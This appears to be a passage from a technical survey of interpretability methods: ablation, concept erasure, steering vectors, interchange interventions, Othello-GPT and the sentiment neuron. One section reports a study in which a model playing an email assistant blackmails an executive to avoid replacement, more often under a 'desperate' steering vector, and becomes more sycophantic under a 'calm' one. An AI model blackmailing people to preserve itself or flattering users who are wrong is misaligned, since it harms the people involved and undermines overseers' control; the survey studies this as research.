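These experiments leave open whether networks that have selective units rely on them, because a network may rely on units it could have learned to do without. They also concern selectivity for classes, whereas the bed unit responds to an object that occurs in several classes.

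### Would removing 37 airplane units matter?

Freiesleben finds the reply by Zhou and colleagues unconvincing. He puts the average loss in class performance at around 8%, with one extreme case of 50%. From this he infers that removing all 37 units that match "airplane" in a ResNet would probably reduce its ability to detect airplanes only slightly.

The text of their paper does not give an average of 8%, so he may have estimated it from the graphs. The closest statement is that, for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points. But even if the average is right, the effect of removing single units is not a safe guide to the effect of removing a group. Suppose a network recognises an airfield if either of two airplane units is active. Removing one of them changes nothing, but removing both destroys the ability.

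Removing groups of units also gives different results from removing single units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that another team confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many units together. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, whereas removing random groups made almost no difference.

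However, the researchers chose these groups for their effect on a class, while the 37 airplane units were grouped only because their activations overlap with airplanes. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Bau and colleagues report removing all the units that match a concept. Freiesleben's prediction could therefore be true, but the published figures don't support it.

More recent work shows how much the choice of units matters. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured each channel's contribution in ResNet-50, which is how much its activity raises or lowers the output for a given picture. A very active channel can have a zero or negative contribution. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together, and formed other groups from the activations for comparison. For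 each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they removed channels from the group that best matched the class.

When channels were chosen by their contributions, removing fewer of them was enough to destroy recognition of a class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left others largely unaffected. If removing 37 units chosen by overlap did little damage, that would count against the claim that those units represent airplanes, but the network might still depend on a different small group.

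A researcher could easily do the missing experiment by removing the 37 units together and comparing the loss for airfields, hangars and runways with the loss for kitchens and forests. Repeating this with many random groups of 37 units from the same layer would show how much loss to expect from removing that many units.

### Removing a property from a whole layer

If many units carry a concept, a researcher can try to remove the concept from all of them at once. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method for this in language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes it as four checks:

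1. Can a probe read the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations?
2. Does the model predict words less well after the property has been removed?
3. Is the loss greater than after removing the same amount of random information?
4. Does performance recover when the researcher supplies the property explicitly?

The original method removes the property by repeated projection. It trains a linear probe, which finds a direction **w** of length 1, and then subtracts the part of the activations **h** that lies along it:

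**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **w**)**w**

It then trains a new probe on what is left, removes the direction which that probe finds, and continues until linear probes fail.

*Amnesic Probing* reports results for six linguistic properties, which clearly show that coactivation and functional role can differ. Probes could read two of the properties with 85% and 83% accuracy, but removing either one barely changed the model's predictions, and the model still predicted about 94% of words correctly. Removing the property that was hardest to read, at 76%, did the most damage, reducing word prediction accuracy to 7%.

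The third check matters here because the method removes more directions for some properties than for others, and removing many directions does damage whatever they contain. When removing a property did serious damage, removing the same number of random directions also did some damage, but generally much less.

Newer methods try to remove only what they have to. The best known is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* recommends as a replacement for repeated projection. After LEACE, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations, and among the linear methods that guarantee this, LEACE changes the activations least. In simplified notation, the formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) is:

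r(**h**) = **h** − W⁻¹PW(**h** − **μ**)

Here **μ** is the average activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in all directions, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. P picks out the directions in which the activations vary with the property. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, there is only one such direction. If the activations already vary equally and independently, W and W⁻¹ cancel, and LEACE sets the activations to their average along that direction, which is mean ablation applied to a direction instead of a unit.

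LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose half of the photographs with airplanes have the value 2 along some direction, the other half −2, and all other photographs 0. The photographs with airplanes and those without both average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns to ignore this direction. But a probe that checks whether the value is far from zero can recognise every airplane, and later layers might do the same. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows a similar case in which the concept remains readable after LEACE.

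*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that also makes the concept harder for nonlinear probes to recover. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer makes the concept harder to recover but leaves less room for the other information in the layer. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) addresses the loss of other information with a method that gives the same guarantee as LEACE and also preserves the covariance between the activations and the labels of a chosen task.

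A removal method designed to preserve task performance is useful for removing gender from a system that screens job applications without making the system worse. It is less suitable for testing functional role, because if the network uses the concept to perform the task, the method may leave part of the concept in place.

### When a loss shows that the network uses a property

Harding sets out what an ideal removal would have to achieve before a loss of performance could show that a model uses a property. Let h(s) be the activations for an input s, a the intervention, and g_Z a probe for a property Z. The ablate condition for Z is:

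H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))

H is entropy, so the condition requires the probe to be less certain after the intervention than before. The condition must hold for every successful probe that plausibly resembles how later layers read the property. Otherwise, the model may still read the property in a way the researcher has overlooked.

The control condition concerns every other property Y:

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

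D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a probability distribution has changed and is zero if nothing has changed. The intervention should leave the outputs of the probes for all other properties roughly the same.

If an intervention meets both conditions, the model uses the property if its output gets worse "in an expected way". Harding illustrates this with a model that has to continue "the man with the children":

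| | Most likely continuations |
|---|---|
| Before the intervention | "is" 99%, "are" 1% |
| Expected result of removing number | "is" 50%, "are" 50% |
| Unexpected result | "was" 99%, "were" 1% |

In the expected case, the model's uncertainty about singular and plural rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. In the unexpected case, the output may also get worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural well, so the intervention must have damaged something else, probably tense. If a probe for tense went from 95% "present" to 5%, the divergence would be 3.8 bits, which clearly violates the control condition.

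Even the expected result can be misleading. To choose "is", the model needs to represent whether each noun is singular or plural, and also the sentence structure, which determines that the verb belongs to "man". An intervention that destroyed only the information about structure could also leave the model assigning similar probabilities to "is" and "are". The output alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the researcher also needs a probe for sentence structure.

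Nobody can meet the control condition exactly, since there is no complete list of other properties. Harding suggests training several probes for each property, controlling for the properties that appear in some plausible explanation of the model's behaviour, and using random interventions of the same size to judge how much disturbance is normal. Including inputs for which the tested property is irrelevant also helps. If the model gets worse on those too, the intervention probably affected more than that property.

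Overlapping directions make it hard to remove one concept without affecting others. Let **u** and **v** be unit vectors representing two concepts, with **u** · **v** = ρ. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that removing **v** by projection reduces the length of **u** to √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.6, **u** keeps 80% of its length, and with ρ = 0.95 it keeps 31%.

A different linear map can remove **v** and preserve **u** exactly, but it has to amplify some other activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). The minimum factor is 1.25 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. The closer the two directions are, the more removing **v** must either weaken the other concept or enlarge some activations beyond their usual size.

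### When removal has no effect

Sometimes removing a concept has no measurable effect because the test task is too easy. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to remove negation and two other concepts from BERT, a language model from Google. The model's score did not drop on one task, which was to fill in "not" or "never". It had scored 96.3% before the removal, and the paper attributes the lack of a drop to the task being too easy. In another measurement, removing negation from a middle layer reduced accuracy from 59% to 45.7%.

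Redundancy is a more serious problem, because other parts may carry the same information as the one removed. Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage redundancy by switching off randomly chosen units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any single unit from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most. Units in the previous layer became more important. If removing one unit from a network trained this way does no damage, that is only weak evidence that the unit doesn't carry the concept.

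Researchers can detect redundancy by removing units in many combinations. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) identify which combinations of remaining units still let the network perform a task. A unit present in all of the successful combinations is essential, while one present in half of them makes no difference.

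In the earlier example, either of the two airplane units is sufficient, so three combinations succeed: both units, only the first, and only the second. The units are dependent, because one must be present whenever the other is missing, even though each seems to matter little on its own, being present in two of the three combinations. Nam and colleagues measure this dependence by comparing the entropy of the whole combinations with the sum of the entropies of the single units. For this pair, the entropy of the combinations is 1.58 bits, which is 14% lower than the sum of 1.84 bits.

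In their own small network, which had learned facts about 350 animals, the average drop was only 4.6%, so the units worked mostly independently. They also found that many highly active units were unimportant for the task. The number of possible combinations of units doubles with each additional unit, so a researcher can examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations in a layer of 512 units.

Other parts can also change their behaviour in response to the ablation, which researchers call self-repair. For example, a unit A in one layer might have an activation of 10 for airplanes, while a unit B in the next layer receives −10 from A and 10 from elsewhere. Normally the two inputs cancel and B is inactive. Removing A raises B's activation to 10, and B then supplies what A used to supply. Because B is normally inactive for airplanes, a coactivation test would not find it, and removing every unit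 that coactivates with airplanes would leave it in place.

Harding recognises that such backup mechanisms can "wash out" the effect of an intervention before it reaches the output. As one remedy, Harding suggests measuring the effect at each later layer by converting that layer's activations into a provisional prediction. If removing A changes the prediction at the next layer but the change disappears at later layers, A had a role and something compensated for its loss. If nothing changes at any layer, it is more likely that A had no role.

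### When removal damages something else

A loss of performance can also be misleading, because the replacement value may have inserted false information or the removed part may have been doing something that every task requires. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how often the second explanation applies to circuits, which are sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They looked for circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models, using 1,000 examples to find each circuit and 200 others to test it.

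Their control for size was to remove a random set with the same number and types of components:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

For most tasks the result was clearly positive, so the circuits mattered more than random components did. Li and Subramani then added a control for specificity. They compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits for the other five tasks. The difference between the two, in percentage points, depended on the kind of part and on the method for finding the circuits:

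| Parts of the circuit | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Large components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Removing the large components for addition hurt performance on addition, but removing those for an unrelated task hurt it almost as much. The circuits consisted largely of the same blocks of neurons, which probably do general work that all the tasks depend on. Li and Subramani removed components in these experiments by setting their activations to zero, and their conclusions still held when they used the mean activation instead.

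Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. Sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers tested in one model, behaved much like neurons. A set of neurons may therefore have a specific role in a task even if the model doesn't use that set every time.

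The same control would work for unit 150. Besides comparing it with random units, a researcher could remove a unit that matters for recognizing kitchens and check whether accuracy on airfields falls as much as it does without unit 150. If it does, the loss from removing unit 150 is no reason to think that the unit has anything to do with airplanes.

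## Testing functional role by changing a part

Removing unit 150 tests only the loose prediction that the scene network will get worse at recognising airfields. Changing a part allows a more precise prediction, because the claim about the part's role then implies a particular new output. In the addition example, forcing the carry to 0 should lower the answer by exactly 10, and merely damaging the network is unlikely to do that reliably.

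### Trees and doors in generated pictures

Bau and colleagues raised and lowered the activations of units in a generative adversarial network that turns 512 random numbers into a realistic image of the outside of a church. The units become active before the image exists, so a "tree unit" can't be detecting trees in it. Coactivation here means that the unit is active where a tree then appears in the image.

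The researchers ranked the units of one layer by their overlap with trees and set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and where a tree had hidden part of a wall, the network drew the wall and its windows. The researchers chose these units for their overlap, not their effect, so the experiment applies both of Freiesleben's conditions to the same part. The ski resort experiment did not do this. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so the 20 units represent trees only to a degree.

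They did the opposite for doors. They forced each of the 20 units that overlapped most with doors to a high value, one that the unit normally exceeds at only 1% of positions. They tried this at every position in 10,000 pictures. New doors appeared readily on buildings, especially in place of a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. The size and style of the door varied with its surroundings, although the 20 values were always the same.

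The door units do not produce a door everywhere, so later layers evidently combine them with information about what surrounds them. A prediction about functional role should therefore also include where the change will have no effect. To tell whether the units represent "door" or something broader, such as "opening in a wall", one would have to count new windows and arches as well as new doors.

### Steering a language model

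In a language model, researchers usually change a direction. They add a vector **v** to the activations **h** of a layer while the model runs:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

This is called steering, and α sets its strength. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran two checks on sparse autoencoder features. For specificity, they checked whether the concept was present in the text when the feature was active. For influence on behaviour, they used steering to check whether raising the feature changed the output in a relevant way. The two checks are close to Freiesleben's conditions, although specificity covers only the precision side of coactivation. In their best-known example, the researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

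Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed from these vectors the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

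In other texts, the vectors were most active in passages that illustrated the corresponding emotion. They also responded to situations described without emotional words. In the sentence "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", the activations changed as the researchers raised X from a safe dose to a dangerous one.

To test functional role, the researchers had the model choose between the two activities in every possible pair from a set of 64, then converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector on its description, and at −0.74 with the activation of the "hostile" vector. The researchers then added a vector to the activations at the descriptions of half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered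 them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had been evenly matched, the model would then pick the one with the added vector 77% of the time for "blissful" and 15% of the time for "hostile".

They repeated this with 35 vectors, and the correlation between a vector's effect and its original correlation with the scores was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than any single effect, because the coactivation data predicted both the direction and the rough size of each change. The vectors also serve as controls for each other, because if any disturbance of this size raised the scores, "hostile" would have raised them too.

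A second experiment used a scenario in which the model plays an email assistant. It learns that an executive is about to have it replaced and that the same executive is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Sofroniew and colleagues then steered it with a strength of 0.05, measured as a fraction of the average length of the activations:

| Vector | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
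|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

The "angry" vector had a less regular effect. Blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. In the transcripts at high strengths, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with and may explain the decline. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail.

These results show that the vectors influence behaviour, but the predictions are less exact than in the arithmetic example. It is easy to explain why desperation leads to blackmail, but it would probably have been just as easy to explain the result if anger or sadness had done so. The experiment with 64 activities is more convincing because its predictions came from measurements.

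### Many directions steer equally well

A direction can steer a model as expected without being the direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small changes, adding a steering vector **v** with strength α shifts the output by approximately αJ**v**, where the matrix J lists how strongly each output depends on each activation. If J**v₀** = 0 for some vector **v₀**, then **v** and **v** + **v₀** have the same effect.

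Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two activations. Adding (1, 0) to the activations then has the same effect on the output as adding (2, −1), since both raise the sum by 1. Measuring the output therefore cannot show which of the two directions represents a concept. Coactivation can help, since activations along the two directions generally differ on the same inputs.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared a steering vector with the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it, using two models and five traits, including formality and politeness. The average difference in effect was 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. Because the altered vector still contained the original one, the experiment does not show that a random direction alone steers as well as a chosen one.

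They also compared vectors obtained in two different ways. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This similarity would be remarkable if both vectors changed the sentiment strongly, but it would mean little if neither did, because any two vectors that barely change the sentiment have similar effects.

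In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the sparse autoencoder features for the same concepts in a Gemma 2 model. The vectors trained specifically to steer had the largest effects, and they were almost at right angles to the features. These vectors may change the output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the concept. Alternatively, the features may describe the concepts incompletely, as with "short" and "starts with S".

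Good control also does not require finding the right part. On two Gemma 2 models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that instructions in the prompt steered the models better than any of the methods that act on activations. A prompt changes many activations at once, so its success is not evidence about any particular one.

### Copying a value from another input

Steering requires the researcher to choose how far to shift a part's value. An interchange intervention avoids this choice by giving the part the value it takes for another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records the part's value, and inserts it while the network processes a base input. The researcher predicts the result from a causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each from others.

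Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are related in the same way. Their causal model has four inputs and three further variables:

- B₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the last two objects are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

A small network, adapted from theirs, can do the same task. Each input x is 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. The first layer has four units:

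H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

With D₁ = H₁ + H₂ and D₂ = H₃ + H₄, the output is:

y = max(0, |D₁ − D₂| − 0.99(D₁ + D₂))

The network answers "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive. The claim to test is that H₁ and H₂ together represent B₁, with both at zero if the first two objects are the same.

The base input is circle, circle, square, circle. D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, so y = 0.01 and the answer is "no". The source input is circle, square, circle, circle. Its first two objects differ, so H₁ = 0 and H₂ = 1. Copying these two values into the base run changes D₁ to 1, so y = 0 and the answer becomes "yes". The causal model gives the same result, because C is 1 when B₁ is changed to 0 and B₂ stays 0.

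Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the prediction of the causal model. The example has 16 possible inputs and therefore 256 combinations of base and source:

| Units copied | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| H₁ only | 69% |
| H₁ and H₂ | 100% |

The first row shows why the accuracy needs a baseline. In half the combinations, base and source have the same value of B₁, so the prediction is that nothing changes. H₁ does better than this baseline but isn't enough, because it registers only one of the two ways the objects can differ.

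If the match holds for all the relevant interventions, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. In Geiger and colleagues' notation, this means:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the causal model, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the corresponding intervention on H, and τ translates the state of the network into values of H's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the causal model.

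When the part is a direction, the researcher swaps only the component along that direction. Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. DAS normally allows only linear maps, which avoids the problem that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to almost any network.

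### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

A much-discussed example uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E6", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on test games was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

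Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Nonlinear probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares in the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a disc of the other colour. They edited the activations in one layer and every later one, because later layers also use information that the first edit does not affect. They then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

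Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler way to do this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes that distinguished "black", "white" and "empty". A researcher who looked only for "black" and "white" directions would have concluded that no direction represents the discs well.

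With these directions, they could edit the board by adding a vector to the activations in each layer. They tested 1,000 positions. If the altered board allowed N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N most likely predictions, and counted both illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them:

| Method | Errors after flipping a disc | Errors after erasing a disc |
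|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence of functional role because the rules of Othello determine the right answer in advance, and the error count includes unwanted changes as well as missing ones. Editing also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model's predictions could not have come from a similar game it had memorised.

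It is less clear which part of the model represents the board. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), editing a single layer also has an effect, but editing several works better. Few steps remain between an edit near the output and the prediction. A successful edit of all layers therefore does not show which layer the model normally uses to turn the board into moves.

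It also does not show that the model always derives its moves from the board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model can't have derived those moves from the complete board. Editing the board in late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the model has several circuits for the task, and that a simpler one may suffice when few squares are empty.

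In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar information about the board in seven language models, though they used probing rather than intervention. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes models trained on several variants of the game. Directions found for the classic rules could edit the models' representation of the board in one variant about as well as that variant's own directions. The two sets of directions were only moderately similar, so here too an effective direction may not be the only one.

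### The right output by the wrong route

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted output through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods, including steering with average differences and distributed alignment search (DAS), often create activations unlike any the network normally has. Even copying values from real inputs can do this. For example, suppose two activations, plotted as a point, normally stay within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though both original points are within it.

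Such departures are harmless if the later layers ignore them. Grant and colleagues give a small example in which they are not. A network has four activations, which feed into three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network chooses class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive, and class B otherwise. Inputs of class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the two class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to an input of class B should turn it into class A:

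| Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B, first input, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Class B, second input, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changes succeed, but in the first, the answer depends entirely on u₃, which is zero for every normal input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. Someone who recorded only the class would count both results as evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

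In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors showed that a search for directions can have the same problem. As in a parasite feature, the direction combines a unit that distinguishes the inputs but does not affect the output with one that can affect the output. Here, though, the second unit is always 0 in normal use, but would make the model write "he" if it became active. Copying the value along this direction from a "he" sentence into a "she" sentence activates the second unit, so the model writes "he" by a route it has never used.

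In reply, Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors disputed how often this happens in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides evidence on this question. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted units stay at zero for every test sentence, leaving the models' behavior unchanged, but can become active when an intervention pushes the activations outside their normal range. By switching the planted units off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

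DAS often relied on these pathways. In a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. In a task where the model had to match verbs to subjects, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in one of the larger models. Gradient descent can settle on any direction that gives the right output, so a high interchange intervention accuracy is weaker evidence if the researcher found the direction by maximising that accuracy.

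Measuring how unusual the changed activations were did not help distinguish misleading successes from genuine ones. In the "he" and "she" task, the misleading successes tended to lie closer to normal activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets even a small change alter the decision.

After an intervention, they therefore forced every later unit they examined back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified most of the misleading successes in which individual units had left their normal range. It mostly failed in a fourth kind of pathway, where each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

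In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range, which supports the view that such illusions are uncommon in practice. However, when DAS could not use the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on verbs appeared to depend on such units. Abnormal combinations could also be more common than these figures suggest, since the same test detected at most 2.6% of the cases that Liu and Chen had planted.

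A successful edit to a layer is also poor evidence that the model stores the edited fact there. In 2023 Peter Hase and co-authors compared two ways of studying where a language model stores a fact, such as the city a landmark is in. One is to disrupt the input and find the layers where restoring the original activations brings back the original answer. The other is to change a layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer. The layers that mattered most in the first experiment were not the ones where editing worked best.

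### Controls

A basic control is to repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length. If they change the output just as much, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction hardly moves the activations along the chosen one. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the cosine between them is typically only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The LessWrong post *finding features in transformers contrastive directions* also hypothesises that networks suppress random disturbances. Directions for related concepts are a harder comparison. To show that a vector represents "desperate" and not negative emotion in general, one should compare it with the vector for "sad".

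Researchers should also measure behavior that the intervention should not change. In the Othello experiments, they did this by counting every wrong move. In the study of Claude, adding the "calm" vector reduced blackmail, but it also made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Subtracting it made the model harsher. A researcher who measured only blackmail would have missed the vector's broader role.

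To keep activations realistic, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS when the changed activations differ from the average activations of real inputs with the intended property. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the changed activations closer to normal ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic test, they searched for the directions using only a version of the penalty. The changed activations were then 0.007 from normal ones, compared with 0.032 when they used only the network's outputs, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. They warn that hidden pathways may remain. Liu and Chen instead penalised abnormal activity in later layers of GPT-2 small. In the "he" and "she" task, the share of successes that relied on easily detectable pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. But when DAS could not use the genuine directions,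 most of its remaining successes were still false.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea during training. A separate model learns the distribution of values that each concept's part normally takes, and replacements come from that distribution.

Finally, researchers should test changes of different strengths, including small and negative ones. If the part has the claimed role, the effect should usually grow with the strength and reverse with the sign, as it did for "desperate". If it doesn't, as with "angry", reading the outputs may reveal why. An effect that appears only at ten times a feature's normal maximum shows what the feature can make the model do, but is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

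## Reading the two results together: sentiment and addition

A part can pass both tests, one of them or neither. For unit 150 and airplanes, the four outcomes would justify different claims:

| Coactivation | Functional role | Justified claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The unit represents airplanes, to the degree measured and for the photographs and predictions tested |
| Yes | No | The unit carries information about airplanes, but the network may not use it for these predictions |
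| No | Yes | The unit matters for recognising airfields, but probably not by representing airplanes |
| No | No | This unit does not represent airplanes, though another part may |

The claim in the first row holds only if airplanes explain both results. Suppose a researcher measures activation on close-ups of airliners but measures the effect of removal on distant views of airfields. The unit might respond to airliners in the close-ups and to runways in the distant views. It would then pass both tests, even though the effect on airfields had nothing to do with airplanes. To check this, the researcher can also record the unit's activation on the airfield photographs and see whether removal does the most damage where an airplane activated the unit.

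If only coactivation succeeds, other units may have made up for the loss, or the network may use the information for a different prediction.

A part that passes only the functional role test may support many kinds of task, like the large components that Li and Subramani found to matter almost as much for unrelated ones. Or it may represent something else, such as runways, or the absence of the concept. If unit 150 fails both tests, one of the other 511 units in its layer, or a direction that combines them, may still represent airplanes.

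### The sentiment neuron

In 2017 Alec Radford and co-authors trained a language model on tens of millions of Amazon product reviews. The model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text step by step and keeps a running list of numbers called its state. Training included no labels for which reviews were positive, but one neuron in the state predicted whether a review was positive well enough that it became known as the sentiment neuron.

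Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, examined how much depends on this neuron. They ran reviews through the language model, took its final state, and trained a separate linear classifier to label each review as positive or negative. They did this with all the neurons, with all except the sentiment neuron, and with the sentiment neuron alone:

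| Reviews | All neurons | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (single sentences about films) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. They conclude that a meaningful amount of information about sentiment lies outside the neuron.

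It is tempting to read the middle column as a failed test of functional role, but Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose two neurons, n₁ and n₂, are both 1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one, and a classifier happens to use only n₁:

| Situation | Classifier's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | n₁ | 100% |
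| n₁ set to zero, same classifier | 0 for every review | 50% |
| n₁ set to zero, new classifier | n₂ | 100% |

The drop to 50% shows that the original classifier relied entirely on n₁. The recovery to 100% shows that n₂ carries the same information. Someone who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that n₁ had no role in the original classifier.

Besides, even without retraining, the experiment would have shown what the classifier relied on, not what the language model uses to predict how a text continues. To test the neuron's role in that prediction, one would hold it at its average while the model runs and check whether the model still predicts an enthusiastic continuation for an enthusiastic review. In a related manipulation, Radford and co-authors had fixed the neuron at a positive or negative value while the model generated text, and published examples of the positive and negative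 reviews it produced. This is evidence of a functional role, although a few examples don't show how reliably the manipulation works.

The sentiment neuron therefore coactivates well with sentiment and probably has some role in the model's writing. The results in the table count against the stronger claim that the neuron contains most of what the model has learned about sentiment. Freiesleben's definition doesn't require this, because one part of a model can represent a concept even if other parts do too.

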